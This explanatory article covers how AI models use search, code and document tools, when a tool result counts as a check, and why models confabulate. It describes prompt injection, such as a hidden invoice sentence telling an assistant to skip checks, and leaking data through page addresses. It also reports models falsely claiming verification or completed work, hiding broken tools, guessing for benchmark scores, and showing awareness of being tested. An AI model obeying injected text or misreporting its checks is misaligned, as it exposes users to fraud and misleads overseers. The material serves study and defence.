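# Tool and retrieval access in AI systems: a means of checking claims and a route for attack

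## How AI systems use search, code and documents

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. On its own, a model can use only what it learned in training and the text it is given, so developers often connect it to software that can search the web, run code and open documents. The assistant can then look up what it would otherwise have to guess. But it also reads web pages and documents written by other people, some of whom may want to mislead it.

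### What a model knows from training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the sources of training data for one family of models: public information from the internet, material from partner organisations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers supply or generate. The finished model has only what its parameters preserve of this text, not a copy it can consult, and they preserve common facts far better than rare ones.

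Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe the frequency of knowledge in web text as following a steep power law, so a few topics appear constantly and most appear rarely. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) ties factual recall to the size of the model and how often the topic occurs in its training text. Among the earlier results that the paper reviews, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy rises with the number of training documents that mention the person or thing in question. Mallen and colleagues found that a model's memory was reliable only for popular subjects. For other subjects, the model needed retrieval, which means finding documents relevant to a question and placing them in the text the model reads.

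Larger models recall more, but even the strongest lack a good deal of specialist knowledge. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in economically relevant fields, is 68%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The questions are hard (an earlier version of the benchmark drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources), so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on everyday queries. When a model lacks a fact, it may still produce a fluent false statement, known as a confabulation or hallucination.

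A model's training knowledge also has a cutoff date, after which the model knows little or nothing. Developers seldom update a finished model, because further training of a large model is often impractical and new data can damage what it has already learned (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025, *LLMLagBench*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives that model, released on 1 September 2026, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, meaning the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model in the same table, the date is February 2025, about a year and a half before Fable 5.1's release.

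A single cutoff date describes a model's knowledge only roughly. Pęzik and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the scores fell. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its knowledge seems to have thinned out nearly two years before the declared date, but the model also declined almost half of the questions in the middle period, so some of the drop may reflect reluctance to answer. Cheng, Marone and colleagues had already found in *Dated Data* (2024) that different parts of the training data have different effective cutoffs, often far from the reported one. One cause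 is that recent copies of the web contain a lot of old text.

Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, but its scores on the *LLMLagBench* test held up for events up to late 2024. Models also don't reliably flag outdated answers. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers called for intervention, it applied older, laxer American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had since set its limit at exactly that level.

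Private facts, such as a customer's order, yesterday's email or a supplier's account number, don't usually appear in training text, so a larger model or a later training cutoff wouldn't supply them.

### One tool call, step by step

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a tool as a program that the assistant can call to perform a specific task, such as fetching a web page or generating an image. A model only produces text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." A tool call is a request in a fixed format, which other software reads and carries out.

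OpenAI's guide to the *harmony response format*, which its gpt-oss models use to read and write conversations, follows one tool call from start to finish. In the example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco.

1. The application sends the model a text that contains the developer's instructions, a list of available tools with the inputs each one takes, and the user's question.
2. The model writes a brief note that it needs the weather tool, and then the request itself: the tool's name and the input "San Francisco". A special marker at the end tells the application to stop generating text.
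3. The application runs the weather tool and gets back a line of data, sunny and 20 degrees.
4. It adds that line to the end of the conversation so far and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model carries on from there, either with an answer for the user or with another request.

An agent is a model that repeats this loop, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. The user may see little of this process. When Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, a single question can trigger several searches before any reply appears. Every round takes time, and Anthropic advises against using tools for tasks a model can do from training alone, such as translation or summarization.

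The model receives only the tool's description and its result, not a record of how the tool produced that result. If the weather service had returned the temperature for San Diego, the line of data would have looked the same. A tool therefore extends what a model can find out only to the extent that the tool and the people behind it are accurate.

The fourth step matters most for security because the result joins the same sequence of text that holds the instructions. In the harmony format, the developer's rules, the user's question, the model's notes and the fetched data form one continuous sequence, distinguished only by short markers and a role name at the head of each message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* instead describes an interface in which the application returns a tool result inside a message with the role "user", which also carries the person's own words, and an inner label identifies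 the content as a tool result.

Developers train their models to respect these labels. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the sources of instructions, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool results have no authority by default, so a model should treat a command on a web page as information about the page. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. However, models learn to follow the ranking through training. A model processes the user's request and a stranger's web page in the same way, and no separate channel guarantees that it will treat them differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully match the specification.

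### What each tool can reveal, and who writes the answer

Web search gives a model access to recent and obscure public facts. The browser tool for gpt-oss, for example, lets the model search the web, open a page and find a phrase within it. Search can greatly improve accuracy. OpenAI's o3 model answered 54% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly without the web, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*, and 95% with browsing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). But search results can include text from anyone who can publish a web page. The search engine's ranking determines which pages the model sees first, and people have long tried to influence that ranking to promote their own pages.

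AI systems can run code to do arithmetic, test whether a program works, or analyse a large spreadsheet. The gpt-oss models, for example, can send Python code to a notebook that runs it for up to 120 seconds and returns the output. The model writes the program, and outsiders don't write the result of a calculation, but their material can still enter through the inputs. A script that totals a column of figures will give a wrong total if the figures are wrong, and a script that downloads data or installs third-party software brings in other people's work. The degree of exposure depends on the code runner's network access. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf, it restricted the command line's network requests to downloading images and certain datasets, such as official government ones.

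Document access gives a model mailboxes, shared drives, company databases and uploaded files, which can contain private facts missing from its training data. A typical document-search tool, like one in Cohere's developer guide, takes a query and the number of documents to return. Software then ranks the collection by relevance and gives the model only the top few, so the model may never receive the document that would have changed its answer.

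These documents differ widely in who can write to them. Only a few employees may be able to edit a payroll database, but anyone with the address can add to a mailbox, so material inside a company's own systems can still come from a stranger. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* classes the body of inbound emails and the text of uploaded files as untrusted content, along with fetched web pages.

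### Reading, holding and acting

"Tool access" covers three powers that an assistant can have separately. It can read outside material, which exposes it to text written by strangers. It can hold private data that attackers may want to steal. It can also act on the world by sending an email, deleting a file or moving money. Anthropic lists fetching fresh data and taking actions with side effects as separate reasons to use a tool, and the *Model Spec* warns that some side effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.

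A weather assistant only reads information. A program that sorts a firm's archive on a machine with no network connection has access to private data but cannot send it anywhere. ChatGPT agent has all three abilities. It can browse the web, open a user's files through connectors to services such as Google Drive, and take actions such as making purchases and sending emails. OpenAI trained it to ask the user for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email.

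Opening a web page sends data out as well as bringing it in, because software must request the page from the server that hosts it. Whoever runs that server can see the address requested, so a misled model could reveal private data by writing it into the address. OpenAI closed this route in GPT-5 by allowing the model to open only stored copies of web pages once it has called a connector. The model therefore sends no live request while private material is in the text it is reading.

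### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant in its accounts department. An invoice for $18,400 arrives by email, apparently from a supplier the firm has used for years. It includes a note that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. A clerk forwards the email to the assistant and asks it to pay the invoice.

Most notices that a business has changed banks are presumably honest, but fraudsters send them too. In what police call business email compromise, the fraudster usually impersonates an executive or a trusted vendor, according to the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put losses from this type of fraud at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

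Without tools, the assistant has only the email and its training. Its training may cover invoice fraud in depth, and the assistant can point out an odd phrase or an urgent tone. But anything it tells the clerk about this particular change is a guess, because the supplier's account number was never in its training text and a careful forgery reads like a genuine notice.

An AI system with tools can check an emailed request to change a supplier's bank details. The firm's payment records hold the old account number and a contact that predates the email. The mailbox may hold earlier messages about a move to another bank, and the supplier's website may carry an announcement. A few lines of code can test whether an international account number has valid check digits, though a thief's real account will also pass that test.

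An attacker can imitate or take over several of these sources. He can send a second email confirming the first, or set up a website that resembles the supplier's. If he has broken into the supplier's mailbox, he can answer the assistant's query himself. The firm's own payment records are much harder to alter, but they show only that the number has changed, which the clerk already knew. The attacker could also hide a sentence in the invoice that tells the assistant to skip its usual checks. If the assistant can make payments as well as look things up, its mistake costs the firm $18,400 before anyone has read its reasoning.

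The cautious response is to run the assistant without search, network access or any document beyond what the task supplies. That would keep out the false website and the second email, but also the payment records. It would not keep out the invoice, which the clerk has to supply and the attacker may have written. Current practice varies. OpenAI turns browsing on by default in ChatGPT, while many of the requests that outside developers send to its models include no browsing tools. When nobody has given a reason for either setting, should an AI system be able to look up outside information by default?

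## When a tool result counts as a check

Some of what an assistant states from memory is false. Outside information can expose the error, but not every tool result does. A check is evidence that could contradict the claim and does not depend on the model's own belief.

In the invoice example, the check digits test whether the new account number is well formed, since a mistyped number would usually fail, but they don't test whether the account belongs to the supplier. Each tool result is evidence about a particular claim, and people can easily mistake it for evidence about a related one.

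How much a pass is worth depends on how many false claims also pass. Let *p* be the share of a model's claims that are true, *t* the share of the true claims that pass a test, and *f* the share of the false claims that pass. The share of passing claims that are true is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 claims are true and that all 80 pass a test. If 10% of the false claims also pass, 82 claims pass and about 98% of them are true. If 90% of the false claims pass, 98 claims pass and about 82% of them are true, which is hardly better than the 80% without a test.

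The relevant *f* is the pass rate among this particular model's mistakes, which is why the definition requires independence from the model's belief. A test may reject random nonsense every time and still pass the model's own errors, if the misunderstanding behind an error also shaped the test. A check is strong when *f* is close to zero and gets weaker as *f* approaches *t*, until the two are equal and a pass carries no information. A low *t* is also harmful, because a model that trusts the test will throw away right answers.

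### Four cases

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules. The model's confidence has no effect on the result. Barring bugs in the checker, *f* is practically zero for the statement as written. The weak point is the translation from ordinary language. If a model writes "every even number greater than ten" where the mathematician meant "greater than two", a flawless proof establishes the wrong theorem. Someone still has to read the formal statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

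A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Suppose a firm gives a 2% discount on invoices paid within 10 days, but a model misreads the limit as 14 days. The model writes the program and a test that expects an invoice paid on day 12 to get the discount. Although the computer runs the code independently of the model's beliefs, the test passes because the model based both the program and the expected value on the same misreading. If the firm's accountant had written the test using the correct rule, it would have failed.

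The model's own test is still a good check on other kinds of error, such as a crash or a call to a function that does not exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination in long conversations, counts invented functions among three types of coding error. One example is a call to `read_jsonl`, which the Python library pandas does not have. Running that line produces an error immediately, even if the model believed the function existed.

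The strength of a search result as evidence depends on who wrote the page and how the model found it. An announcement on a supplier's long-established website is fair evidence that the supplier has changed banks, since a thief would have to break into the site to post a false one. Five news pages that reprint one press release count as one piece of evidence, because a mistake in the release would appear in all five. If the model includes the suspected answer in its query, it will tend to find pages that agree with that answer.

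A company's internal document is often the best check on what the company decided or recorded, but a much weaker check on whether the record is true. For example, if an email describes a bank account as a supplier's usual one, the firm's payment records can show that it isn't. To find out whether the supplier has changed banks, the firm can phone the contact listed in those records, who could confirm or deny it.

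Internal documents may also lack the answer, and models sometimes invent one. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models with questions about facts that were absent from a supplied collection of documents. GLM-4.5 invented an answer 2.1% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B did so 38.8% of the time. Llama answered 86.3% of the questions correctly when the documents contained the fact, so a model's skill at finding facts is a poor guide to whether it will invent missing ones.

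### Looked-up answers and citations

A lookup is a check if the model already had an answer that the result could contradict. Much retrieval involves no such check. If a model has no idea what a customer's order number is and looks it up, it has no earlier claim to test, and its answer is only as accurate as the database. The distinction also matters to people who measure search ability. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether search agents are searching or only verifying what they already know, so it also has the models answer without search tools.

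Even a true statement made after a lookup may not be supported by the result. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) examined models that explore databases and report what they find, and looked for correct statements that the query results could not support. Most models produced none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.1%, presumably because it drew on information from its training.

A citation can make a claim look as if someone has already checked it. Fan and colleagues tested this by asking models to give sources with their factual claims. Their automated judge then opened the cited works in full, including PDFs, and checked whether each work existed as described and whether it supported the sentence. In one of their examples, a sentence cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change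 over time.

Search fixes bad references much better than it fixes unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its rate of claims that the cited source didn't support from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the full text, which the models often couldn't open because it was a PDF. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the support figures don't measure how many claims were false. The judge also disagreed with human annotators on about 12% of its verdicts about support.

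Some models still often cite references that don't exist. Across ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found rates of invented references from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models in that study also gave far fewer references than the rest, so caution may partly explain their lower rates. A false citation can also mislead a model that reads it. When *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) attached false citations to claims, hallucination rose in all three models tested, though these were small or fairly old.

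### Why rereading adds little

Developers can also ask a model to review its own answer. This doesn't expose the model to text from untrusted sources, so if such reviews caught most errors, a model without tools or retrieval would be at little disadvantage.

Early papers reported large gains from such self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains arose because experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the correct answers were used this way, but fell to 38.1% after one round of review without them. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds without them.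 Under the standard review prompts, every model scored lower on every test than it had with its first answers.

The model judges the error with the same parameters that produced it, usually with the same text in view. This makes *f* high, because a model that reached an answer through a false belief will tend to approve the answer for the same reason. Telling the model to look for problems can also lower *t*. Huang and colleagues argue that a good first prompt should already have produced the model's best answer, and that asking for criticism may just push it towards a different one.

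Huang and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from nine separate attempts raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 76.7% to 88.2%. When copies of the model debated each other, also using nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%. Voting cancels random errors but can't remove a mistake that most of the attempts share.

A few months earlier, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had tested revision with and without outside evidence. A model drafted an answer, searched Google, read up to 400 characters of the top page, wrote a critique and revised, for up to three rounds. For comparison, the model also revised using evidence it had to generate itself. On one set of 500 factual questions, ChatGPT's drafts were right 51.8% of the time. Revision without search raised that to 55.2%, and revision with search raised it to 62.0%. On another set, which required combining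 several facts, the figures were 32.7%, 33.1% and 40.3%.

Some of that improvement may come from search supplying answers missing from the draft. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, object to comparisons in which only the revision step can search, since search could have improved the first answer too. Gou and colleagues had also run a fairer comparison, starting from answers that already drew on search. Revision then raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.4% on the first set but lowered it from 39.1% to 37.9% on the second. So consulting outside evidence again during revision can help, though less reliably than the main comparison suggests.

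Their results for code are more modest. After revision, ChatGPT's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with a code interpreter and to 77.0% without one. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it. Running the code probably added so little because a program that multiplies where it should divide still runs without error. Kamoi and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the wider literature up to May 2024 that self-correction works well where feedback is reliable, as with code interpreters and proof assistants. They found no convincing evidence that prompting alone was enough in general tasks.

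Later results are more encouraging for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that, pooled across models, rereading improved results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding a solution is hard, but anyone can test a proposed one by substituting the values. Rereading removed about two-thirds of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones.

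On SAT problems, a model can check its answer by rereading the question and substituting the answer into the formula, which provides a test independent of the model's beliefs. This check is only as reliable as the substitution. Questions of expert knowledge contain no such test. On a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, which looks more like guessing again than detecting errors. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains from both rereading and outside sources, with steadier gains from outside sources.

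Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, reread their work without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight of these models wrote on mathematics problems after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the existing answer. The later passages took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

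One obstacle to self-correction seems to be that the model wrote the error itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and compared how often 14 open-source models reached the right answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to do so when the error was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank this gap by 89.3%, so the models often knew enough to fix it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session to remove this obstacle.

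However, planted errors are easier to catch than a model's own. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and not corrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That implies an *f* of roughly 90% or more for those errors, even when they are attributed to someone else. Some of the remaining failures may be due to missing knowledge, which a fresh session cannot supply.

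### What search adds

OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 contains several factuality tests whose figures are easy to misuse. In a sample resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. On SimpleQA, without the web, the same model answered 40% of questions wrongly. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of browsing, because SimpleQA uses deliberately difficult questions and counts whole answers, whereas the first test counts individual claims in everyday chats. OpenAI gives no result for those chats with browsing off.

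A fair comparison keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes only the search setting. The same OpenAI card does this for LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. Its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give the error rates. For more recent models, Fan and colleagues compared both settings on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested both settings on facts that change quickly, using three search tools.

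| Questions | Model | Measure | Search off | Search on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o3 | Wrong answers | 46% | 4.6% | OpenAI |
| FActScore | o3 | False claims | 24.2% | 5.7% | OpenAI |
| FActScore | gpt-5-thinking | False claims | 3.7% | 1.0% | OpenAI |
| LongFact (people, places and objects) | gpt-5-thinking | False claims | 1.4% | 0.8% | OpenAI |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hallucination rate | 60.0% | 30.2% | Fan and colleagues |
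| HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | Hallucination rate | 53.8% | 38.2% | Fan and colleagues |
| Rapidly changing facts | GPT-5.4 | Right answers | 48.6% | 70.1% (OpenAI search), 41.0% (Tavily), 36.1% (DDG) | *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* |

Search removes most errors when a question has a short, published answer. ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, below o3 with browsing. OpenAI found that in some cases the agent's more thorough research had turned up possible flaws in the grading, such as reliance on inaccurate Wikipedia pages.

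Search made some results on HalluHard worse, which the averages don't show. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate halved in coding but rose slightly on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate fell greatly on medical guidelines and research questions but rose slightly in coding, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Gains are also small where finding a fact is only part of the problem. On the expert questions of *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), five leading models gained between 1.50 and 5.17 points from their providers' search tools. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found lower accuracy with search on two multiple-choice tests, one about safety and one about social bias. In contrast, models in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) checked claims about facts that go out of date, such as sports results and company figures. Search raised their accuracy by 27.0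 to 42.1 points, excluding questions they declined to answer.

### Where a lookup goes wrong

A model can check a claim against a document only if it finds the document, and much of the loss in accuracy occurs before it does. *CORTEX* (2026) tested searching separately from reading, using questions that draw on two documents in a pool of 6,000. GPT-5.4 answered 47.2% of one type of question correctly from memory and 96.1% when the researchers gave it the right pair. A single search added from 0.3 to 37.6 points, depending on the model. Models that searched repeatedly still scored well below what they achieved when given the right documents, so poor queries or poor ranking kept them from evidence they could have used.

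The search tool accounts for part of this. GPT-5.4 did better without search than with two of the three tools in the table, although a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved with all three. Knowing that an assistant has search turned on is therefore of little use without knowing which search engine it uses.

Models can also answer from the short extracts a search engine returns, without opening the pages. On sports questions in *Retrieved but Not Read*, open models that relied on these extracts gave outdated answers in 53 of 262 cases (20.2%), compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. The second group is small, and the models chose when to open a page, so easier questions could explain part of the difference. Still, opening the page is an easy precaution, since an extract may predate the latest result.

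A model may fail to use the right document even when that document is provided. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* includes a controlled test on 64 questions in which the researchers mixed the document containing the answer with distracting ones. Accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 62.5% whether there were 5 distracting documents or 20, and the position of the right document made no clear difference.

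## What a model does when it cannot check

Search prevents many factual errors, so a model without it will be wrong more often. The harm from those errors depends on what the model writes when it can't check. Suppose the accounts assistant has no access to the payment records, and the clerk asks whether the supplier has really changed banks.

The assistant could abstain, saying that it can't tell from the email and that the clerk should phone the supplier on a number the firm already holds. It could answer with stated uncertainty, saying that the notice looks genuine but that it has nothing to compare it with. It could confabulate, stating as fact that the supplier moved to the new bank last spring. Or it could claim to have made a check that it never made, writing that the new account number matches the firm's records.

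If the assistant abstains or admits its uncertainty, the clerk still has a reason to phone. A confabulated answer weakens that reason, and a false claim to have checked nearly removes it, since few people repeat work that seems to have just been done. The false claim does damage even when the answer is right. In the earlier example, a good test raised the share of true claims from 80% to about 98%, so a clerk who wrongly believes the answer was tested will be about 98% confident in it when only 80% confidence is warranted.

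### Whether the model knows what it lacks

A model can tell the user that it could not check a claim if its list of tools contains no search tool or if a search returns an error message. But if a search tool returns an empty list when its connection fails, the model cannot distinguish the failure from a search that found nothing, and it may report in good faith that no record of the bank change exists. Developers can prevent this mistake by making the tool return an explicit error.

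A model can also correctly report that it has no search tool but fail to identify when it needs one. Llama 3.1 applied outdated American thresholds to the blood lead question. A reminder that it couldn't search would have helped only if it had also identified that the rules might have changed.

Models have some information about what they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity, and its answers to questions about its own confidence, help to predict whether it is right. But models often guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each model gave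 a different wrong title without searching the web.

If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, that is a strong sign it is guessing. A developer can look for such disagreement without any outside source. Agreement is less informative, since the attempts may share a mistake.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confabulation partly to the initial stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They compare writing valid statements with the seemingly easier task of telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can do the easier task after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on a mix of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

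generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| is the number of possible errors. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it is usually small after this stage of training. So a model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also write wrong birthdays.

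Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so those the training text rarely mentions are especially hard. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Models don't have to confabulate. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a very poor predictor of text. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that such training often fails to do this because of how developers test their models.

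Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other 30 is right one time in five. Model A abstains on those 30 and Model B guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
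| Model B | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 |

Model B wins under the usual scoring despite making 24 false statements. Guessing raises the expected score however poor the odds, because even a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday is better than a certain zero. The usual scoring also gives no credit for partial knowledge. A model that knows only the season of the birthday scores no better for answering "sometime in autumn" than for abstaining, whereas a specific date might be right.

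A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *q* of being right gains *q* − (1 − *q*)*k* on average, which is positive only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is nine points.

The right confidence threshold depends on what an error costs. In the invoice case, suppose a phone call would expose any fraud and take $20 of staff time. A wrong payment loses $18,400, so paying without the call makes sense only if the chance of fraud is below about 0.1%. An assistant that answers whenever it is more than half sure would take far too much risk in this job.

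*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests with no "I don't know" option. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They expect additional hallucination tests to help little, because tests that reward guessing would still far outnumber them.

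Their argument depends on developers training models towards this kind of score. There is good evidence that training rewards affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers based on an automatic check, and added a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the proposed remedy but doesn't establish that benchmark scoring caused the guessing in commercial models, whose developers choose their own training rewards.

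Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search turns up nothing useful, a model still scores better by guessing than by reporting that it found nothing useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. It counts retrieval and tool use among the effective remedies for hallucination but finds that the problem persists in the most advanced models.

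### How often current models abstain

Some tests do penalise errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on the public part of AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall mentioned earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave the model no search tool and subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, counting each abstention as zero.

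Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, which is the share of questions it answered right minus the share it answered wrong. The two shares can't total more than 100%, so at most 21.5% of its answers were wrong. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so the additional answers seem to have been right about half the time.

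Under this scoring, answering at even odds neither gains nor loses points on average. If a model does answer at those odds, a user without a search tool gets more answers but also more falsehoods, and the score does not show which matters more for the task.

Models differ widely in how readily they abstain, as the earlier comparison of GLM-4.5 and Llama-3.1-70B showed. Turning off search will therefore affect them quite differently, even if they have the same amount of knowledge.

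### Claims of checks that never took place

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called Broken Search Tool. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version on two cheaper models in the new family. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

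OpenAI reports these ratios without the underlying rates, which would be more useful to users. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so a tenfold difference puts Astra's rate at 10% or less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* that GPT-5.6 Sol usually didn't report the broken tool. If so, Sol failed more than half the time and Astra more than 5% of the time. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour, so the rates in ChatGPT are probably lower.

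A model fails the test if it doesn't mention the missing tool, even if it answers correctly from memory. The ratio doesn't separate this failure from inventing search results, which is much more harmful.

A companion test, Coding Deception, covers false reports more directly. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to lead a model to mislead the user, and counted final messages that falsely reported completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's at maximum effort, and in the later run GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times GPT-6 Sol's. False claims of verification are only part of these totals. OpenAI warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use because of how it chose the tasks.

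Researchers disagree about how far these gains extend. Mowshowitz points out that a user will probably notice a missing search anyway, so a model has little to gain by hiding it. He quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that training against the misbehaviours developers detect can improve the measurements without changing what the model is trying to achieve. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that Astra's improvements came from more general techniques and that OpenAI doesn't train models to score well on its alignment tests.

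Astra also shows more awareness of being tested. In simulated coding tasks, its written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The test results are good evidence that Astra more often admits when a tool is obviously broken, but weaker evidence that it will admit to skipping a check when nobody is likely to find out.

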